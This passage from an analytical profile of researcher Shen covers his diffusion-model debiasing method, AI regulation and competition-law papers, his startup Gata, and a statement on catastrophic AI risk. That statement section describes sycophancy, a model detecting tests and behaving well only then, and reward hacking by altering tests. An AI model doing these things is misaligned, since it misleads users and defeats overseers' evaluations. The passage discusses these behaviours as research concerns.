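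Their adjustment sets Aₜ to 1 and Bₜ to the identity matrix, leaving −Σ ∂εₜ/∂θ. The model still learns from every step, but training treats the partly finished image entering each step as fixed, ignoring how earlier steps shaped it. Setting Bₜ to the identity was enough to make the loss fall, and setting Aₜ to 1, which weights the steps equally, made training more stable.

The result is no longer the true gradient of the loss. Because it ignores real interactions between steps, following it is not guaranteed to lower the loss in general, and its justification is that it worked in the experiments. In his CV, Shen presents the method as a way to optimise diffusion models for any differentiable objective "where score/flow matching and RL [reinforcement learning] fail". The formula applies to any such objective, but the paper's main experiments are about fairness and do not compare the method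 with reinforcement learning.

### Results and image quality

The experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person", with 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. In the main experiments, training changes only a small add-on to the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt. A run takes about 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

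The bias score is the difference in frequency between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. For gender, 0 means an even split and 1 means every face is the same gender. The maximum is lower with more groups, at 0.5 for the paper's four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations of gender and race. The original model's scores of 0.67, 0.42 and 0.21 are therefore all high. The table compares methods, and each column shows the bias that the method was trying to reduce.

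| Method | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| debiasVL (removes biased directions from the encoded prompt) | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Unified Concept Editing (edits the model's attention weights) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ethical Intervention (adds a sentence about equality to the prompt) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Concept Algebra (removes biased directions from the noise estimates) | 0.47 | – | – |
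| Shen and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A gender score of 0.67 means a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.23 means about 62 to 38. Even a balanced model would score about 0.10, because the test draws only 60 images per occupation and chance alone makes some batches uneven.

The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to the rival methods. Unified Concept Editing was trained on 37 occupations, as in its original paper, while Shen's method was trained on 1,000. DebiasVL was very sensitive to prompt wording. It raised the model's gender score from 0.61 to 0.98 in the comparison, but cut it to 0.38 with the prompt "A photo of a {occupation}." and the larger training set. Shen's method still did better than any of these results.

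Correcting bias in one attribute can make another worse. Training to reduce racial bias alone raised gender bias from 0.67 to 0.74. Training on gender and race together lowered gender bias to 0.16 and racial bias to 0.09, but reduced the share of older people from 20% to 15%. Shen and colleagues then added a target of 75% young and 25% old, and got 24.8% old without losing the other improvements. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could meet it by making all the young people white women and all the old people Black men.

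The improvement carried over only partly to prompts worded differently. On 40 captions such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", racial bias fell from 0.39 to 0.30. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", gender bias fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Adding more kinds of prompt to the training data helped with sports and descriptions of people, but the model then produced more faces that blended male and female features.

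In the main tests, the match between image and prompt, as measured by a separate model, stayed at 0.39. Shen also looked through images from 19 prompts by real users and found that some faces had unnatural skin, some cartoons became noisier, and Snoop Dogg became harder to recognise. He cautions that this was one person's judgement of a small sample. When asked for a painting of a woman, the altered model still drew women, and more of them were Asian, but there was no similar increase in Black or Indian women.

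Which part of the model to train also matters. Learning just five artificial words to put before the prompt reduced gender bias to 0.24, nearly as much as changing the text encoder. Changing both the text encoder and the U-Net, the network that removes the noise, gave the best score, 0.17. But changing the U-Net damaged skin texture and led the model to produce faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and Shen saw as the other. The paper therefore recommends changing the prompt or text encoder.

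### Whose categories and whose target

That failure points to a deeper objection to the method, which balances the gender and race that a classifier assigns to faces. Generated people have no gender or race of their own to check those labels against. The paper uses separate classifiers for training and evaluation, which guards against images that exploit the errors of only one, but both may have learned the same stereotypes about what a woman or an Asian person looks like.

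The racial categories are also coarse. They come from the FairFace dataset, which has seven, but classifiers could not reliably distinguish some of them, so the paper merges White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic people into one group. A model could therefore get a perfect score by filling this group's quarter of the images entirely with white faces, leaving out Middle Eastern and Latino people.

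Shen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that relying on faces may marginalise people with atypical features, and that fixed categories don't account for non-binary people or people of mixed race. One alternative is to use the image generator's own representation of each group, but they doubt this would be any less stereotyped. They know of no fully satisfactory solution.

Shen and his co-authors let the user set the target. They argue that views of fairness vary with the context and that equal shares may not always be ideal, so the method accepts any distribution. Choosing a target explicitly is an improvement on inheriting whatever mix the training data produced. It does not settle who should choose when a company sets one target for millions of users, or whether images of an occupation should reflect its current workforce or show equal shares of each group. A user could also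 apply the method to make a model's output less balanced.

Some researchers have since sought similar control without retraining. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) addresses how to match a distribution of attributes during generation. It cites FairGen, a 2025 method by Mintong Kang and colleagues that controls sensitive attributes by guiding the model's intermediate results. This approach is attractive because a new target need not require another two days of training. But the 2026 paper deals with models that take no text prompt, so it is not a direct replacement for Shen's method.

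Shen's CV also lists "patents in US and China" from the internship, with links to US20250111553A1 and CN119721286A. The suffixes A1 and A show that the linked documents are published applications, not granted patents.

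## AI regulation, concern about catastrophic risk, and a startup, 2023–2026

In the last two years of his doctorate, Shen also worked on regulation. He led a paper on whether anyone can check that AI systems follow government rules, and co-wrote another on EU competition law. He then left academic research for a startup.

### Rules that experts can check

Regulatable AI is AI built so that outsiders can check whether it meets legal or policy requirements. In *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Shen, Brown, Tao and colleagues (2024) ask what technical advances this would take. Seven of the eight authors were at NUS, and the eighth, Finale Doshi-Velez, was at Harvard. A longer preprint by Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, has more examples and the full wording of the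 rules.

The rules come from two checklists for governments that buy or use AI: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, and the World Economic Forum's AI Procurement in a Box, a set of guidelines tried out in Britain and Brazil. For each group of requirements, Shen and colleagues ask what experts can check now, what needs new methods, and what needs help from fields such as law and social science. They assume there are enough qualified reviewers, which many governments could not count on.

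Canada requires departments to monitor an automated system's outcomes on a schedule for unintended results and breaches of the law. Monitoring is fairly easy once someone has chosen what to measure. Software can learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when the inputs, the outputs or a fairness measure drifts, but it detects only the kinds of change that someone has specified.

Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If a department tracks 100 measures, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, it will have at least one false alarm on about 63% of days. Making the alarms less sensitive means missing more real problems. Shen and colleagues also ask what records to keep so that auditors can later check for unfairness to a group nobody had considered.

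Systems that keep learning after deployment are even harder to monitor, because they may start cheating while their scores stay high. A self-driving car might pass closer to pedestrians, or cut through streets where children play, well before it causes an accident. Even with perfect measurements, engineers could not decide alone how much change is acceptable.

Canada also requires a "meaningful explanation" whenever an automated decision denies someone a benefit or service. One existing technique is to find the smallest change to a person's details that would reverse the decision. For example, a hypothetical lender might approve applicants whose income minus half their debt is at least $40,000. An applicant with an income of $42,000 and a debt of $10,000 would fall $3,000 short, and could qualify by earning $3,000 more or paying off $6,000 of debt. The first change is smaller in dollars,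 but the second may be easier for her, so the explanation depends on how the software measures the size of a change. For images, where each number is the brightness of a pixel, it is unclear what a useful explanation would look like.

The technique also fits the Canadian rules less well than the paper suggests. The directive separately requires departments to tell people about their "recourse options" for challenging a decision, but in the paper, recourse means a change to the input that produces the desired output. Advice on paying off a debt does not help someone who thinks the lender got the facts wrong. Shen and colleagues partly recognise this. They give the example of a person who doubts the result of a COVID test based on voice recordings. That person may need an ordinary test more than an explanation of which vocal features mattered.

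The magazine version also misstates the World Economic Forum's guidance by including "exactly how a machine-learning model has arrived at a result" among the things an explanation should cover. In the full passage, which the preprint reproduces, the Forum calls this "less important" if the supplier can show logical steps to the outcome. The difference matters because nobody can yet explain exactly how a large neural network reaches its results.

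The table summarises the other five areas.

| Area | Possible now | Needs new methods | Needs other disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Find outliers, likely labelling errors and imbalances between known groups | Predict how flaws in the data will affect the finished system | Settle questions of consent and copyright |
| The model as a whole | Build readable models for tabular data and partly explain neural networks | Build readable models for images and audio | Decide what to disclose, and to whom |
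| The model's objective | Split a task into parts and map trade-offs between goals | Measure how well a mathematical objective matches a policy goal | Clarify the policy goal itself |
| Privacy | Limit what a model reveals about any one person, usually at some cost in accuracy | Reduce that cost and stop generators from copying their training data | Decide how strict the guarantee should be |
| Human involvement | Flag uncertain cases for a person to review | Prevent over-reliance and make emergency handovers safe | Decide which people to involve, and when |

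The article is most useful for separating these kinds of problem, since a better algorithm will not settle a dispute about what the law should demand. It does not rank the gaps, so a government could not use it to decide which to fund first. Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall later led more than 30 experts in a larger project on the technical side of AI governance, which interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* summarises.

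### Generative AI and the Digital Markets Act

Shen also helped organise a working group on algorithms, law and policy at EAAMO Bridges, a research network formerly called MD4SG. According to EAAMO's *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, Ayşe Gizem Yaşar led one of the network's projects, on generative AI and EU competition rules, and Shen was one of her co-authors. The co-authors are listed alphabetically, so Shen's position doesn't show how much he contributed. Shen's CV also lists a 2024 AInet fellowship from DAAD, the German academic exchange service.

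The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. It applies only to listed types of service, such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. Yasar, Chong and colleagues (2024) argue in a working paper from the London School of Economics that the EU should add generative AI to the list.

Without that change, the Act covers generative AI mainly when an existing gatekeeper builds it into a listed service. In a long abstract of *Integration of Generative AI in the Digital Markets Act*, Yasar and her co-authors name four advantages that could make AI developers gatekeepers themselves: being early, having the money for computing power, holding large amounts of data, and combining AI with services such as search and email. Being early helps only if the company can then expand quickly. Google and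 Microsoft have most of these advantages, but the Act already covers several of their services. The case for a new category is therefore strongest for a company like OpenAI, whose main product is AI.

Some existing duties would carry over easily to generative AI, such as the ban on combining people's personal data across services without their consent. Yasar and colleagues suspected that other duties would not address the problems specific to generative AI, and were still studying whether new ones were needed.

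The EU has not adopted the proposal. The European Commission concluded in its first review of the Act, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026), that the law "does not need to be amended". By then it had designated seven gatekeepers, none of which mainly develops AI models, and no virtual assistants. It promised to examine whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, which would bring them under the Act without a new category. In questions and answers on its *DMA Review*, the Commission said that two years of experience was too little to justify changing the law.

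The Commission has meanwhile used the existing rules to help AI companies compete with Google. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival AI assistants equal access to Android features, and users are due to see the changes from July 2027. Google must also share search data with competitors from January 2027, including chatbots with search functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). These measures partly address Yasar and colleagues' concern about the advantage of companies that combine AI with other services. But they treat independent AI developers as challengers, whereas Yasar and colleagues warned in the working paper that these developers could become gatekeepers too.

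On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's search function must now meet duties such as risk assessments and independent audits. The designation does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, and the gap that Yasar and colleagues identified still concerns some observers. ICLE's white paper on AI agents, *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, warns that the Digital Markets Act could soon become outdated because its drafters did not have AI specifically in mind.

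### Shen's statement on catastrophic risk

Shen made his clearest public statement on AI risk on an undated homepage that he wrote as he was finishing his PhD. He described his long-term goal as addressing "catastrophic AI risks", by which he meant the social risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superhuman AI. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

He noted that theorists expect these risks to arise once AI passes certain levels of capability, and found it "striking" that some had already shown signs in existing systems. He gave three examples:

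- **Sycophancy** is telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistake.
- **Situational awareness** is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, including whether someone is testing it.
- **Reward hacking** is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program it checks.

Shen considered current safety methods "not well-equipped" to deal with these risks in future superhuman systems. He did not explain why, but his examples suggest that any safety method relying on ratings and test scores could miss the problem, especially if the system is more capable than the people checking it. Sycophancy can win good ratings from users, a model that recognises a test can behave well only during the test, and reward hacking raises scores without improving the work.

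This concern overlaps with his earlier research. Redefine had tested a failure that became more common in larger models, and the regulation preprint lists reward hacking among the risks that researchers cannot yet connect well to the mathematical objectives they choose. In his short statement, Shen gave no probability or date for a catastrophe and did not describe how one would happen. Early signs of these behaviours do not show that catastrophe is likely.

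He was looking for two kinds of work: practical studies of catastrophic risk in existing systems, and technical methods more likely to work on superhuman ones.

### Gata and the case for decentralised AI

Shen then co-founded a company, Gata, in Singapore. His CV dates his time as co-founder to 2024–2025. Gata aimed to run AI on computers belonging to many people instead of in the data centres of a few large companies. In April 2025 it announced a $4 million seed round (early funding for a startup). ChainCatcher's *Gata announced the completion of a $4 million seed round financing* (2025) lists YZi Labs, IDG Blockchain and Maelstrom Fund among the investors.

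Gata's first product, DataAgent, let people lend spare computing power through a web browser to run AI models that generated training data for other models. The company presented this as a replacement for manual labelling. Gata planned to add decentralised inference (running trained models across many people's computers) and decentralised training later. In his CV, Shen describes the company as "building" decentralised inference, but does not say that it finished doing so.

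According to the CV, he also grew an app that collected people's ChatGPT conversations, reaching more than 15,000 users and 3.5 million conversations, or about 230 per user. Gata's press releases gave far larger user totals for the company as a whole. Both sets of numbers come from people with an interest in making Gata look successful.

Shen, who used the name Oliver in the company's publicity, argued for the project on the grounds that large cloud companies' profit margins raised costs and restricted access to AI. In an announcement by Walrus, a decentralised storage provider working with Gata, he said that companies such as Amazon Web Services were "extracting 39% operating margins" from an $80 billion AI cloud market.

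High margins leave room for cheaper competitors, but scattered home computers may not be able to compete, because large models need chips that exchange data quickly, which is much easier inside a data centre. In the same announcement, a Walrus executive called data access "prohibitively expensive" for decentralised AI and presented her company's storage as the solution.

Shen also promoted Gata in a WAGMI Ventures Podcast interview, *Accelerating AI through Decentralization, with Oliver Shen (Gata AI)*, about his path from an earlier project called Aggregata. According to the episode description, Gata is breaking "data and compute monopolies" while letting users keep ownership of their data, and it has a partnership on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. This addresses one privacy problem, since people would otherwise hand unencrypted data to strangers'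 machines.

Gata's concern about a few companies controlling computing power and data echoes the Digital Markets Act paper. Its promise of "censorship-resistant" AI is harder to reconcile with Shen's work on regulation. In the 2023 preprint, he and his co-authors wanted safeguards against misuse, such as using a drug-discovery model to design biochemical weapons. Such limits are harder to enforce when no single operator can switch a system off. The funding and partnership announcements do not address this problem.

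### Reinforcement learning in 2026

In his CV dated 28 February 2026, Shen says he is "passionate about scaling Reinforcement Learning" for complex real-world tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and researchers most often study reward hacking in this setting. Shen is interested in tasks that take many steps and combine different kinds of input, such as text and images. He calls fairness, robustness, safety and governance his "earlier work".

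A copy of his homepage from April 2026 has the same description. On it, Shen refers to Gata only as "a venture-backed AI startup". Neither page repeats his statement about catastrophic risk or lists a job after Gata.
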